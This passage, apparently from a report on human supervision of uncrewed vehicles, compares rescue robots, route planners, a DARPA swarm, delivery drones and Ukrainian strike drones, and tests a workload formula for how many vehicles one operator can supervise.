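| Rescue robots | Drove, then selected pictures | Found and marked victims | About 8 with waypoints, 12 self-driving | Driving, then spotting victims |
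| MIT planner | Assigned tasks and planned routes | Labelled targets, approved plans and attacks | 4, the only number tested | No limit found, but frequent replanning hurt |
| DARPA swarm | Chose vehicles, planned routes, read tags | Started plans, gave tactics, dealt with failures | Over 100 simulated at once | Equipment failures and blocked drones |
| Delivery drones | Flew the whole delivery | Watched traffic and weather, paused flights | About 76 in simulation | No limit found, but pilots missed weather changes |
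| Ukrainian drones | Flew to the target area | Guided the last minutes or confirmed targets | Up to 5 bombers, usually 3 strike drones | Time needed for each strike, crews and radio links |

The rescue robots fit the budget best. Wang and colleagues found that driving limited capacity when operators had to set waypoints. Once software did the driving, most of the remaining losses came from spotting victims.

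The Illinois pilots also fit, because the autopilot took over the steering but not the search or the inspections. In the Air Force's tests of search munitions, planning time grew almost in proportion to the number of munitions, much as the formula assumes.

The number of Ukrainian bombers one pilot can supervise is consistent with the calculation but has not leveled off, because the pilot still handles the last few minutes of each strike. The number is closer to leveling off for reconnaissance drones, since someone may have to watch the video for most of the flight.

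The budget fits the delivery drone results only roughly. Handling and judgment per vehicle are both close to zero, so the formula allows an almost unlimited fleet. The pilots spent most of their viewing time watching other air traffic, which reduces *A* instead of adding to *h* or *j*. The formula also describes an average minute, so it leaves out the storms and network failures that would probably set the real limit.

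Nobody has tested the budget's prediction for the MIT planner. The best operators were busy 44% of the time with four vehicles. If all their work grew in proportion to the number of vehicles, they would be busy 70% of the time with about six. If most of it depended instead on the number of targets, they could supervise many more vehicles in the same area.

The Tomahawk results are harder to explain, because performance dropped at 16 missiles even though the number of new targets stayed the same. Extra status messages may have caused the drop. Or each decision may have taken longer because the operator had more missiles to compare, in which case *s* depends on *N* and the formula overestimates capacity for large groups.

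The four-aircraft experiments at MIT fit poorly because much of the trouble came from operators attending to the wrong things or not noticing problems. Handling known problems faster would not have prevented this.

The swarm only partly fits the budget. Software read the tags and handled most of the flying, so the budget would predict that one operator could supervise many vehicles. It would also predict that workload rises with the number of vehicles, but workload did not rise steadily.
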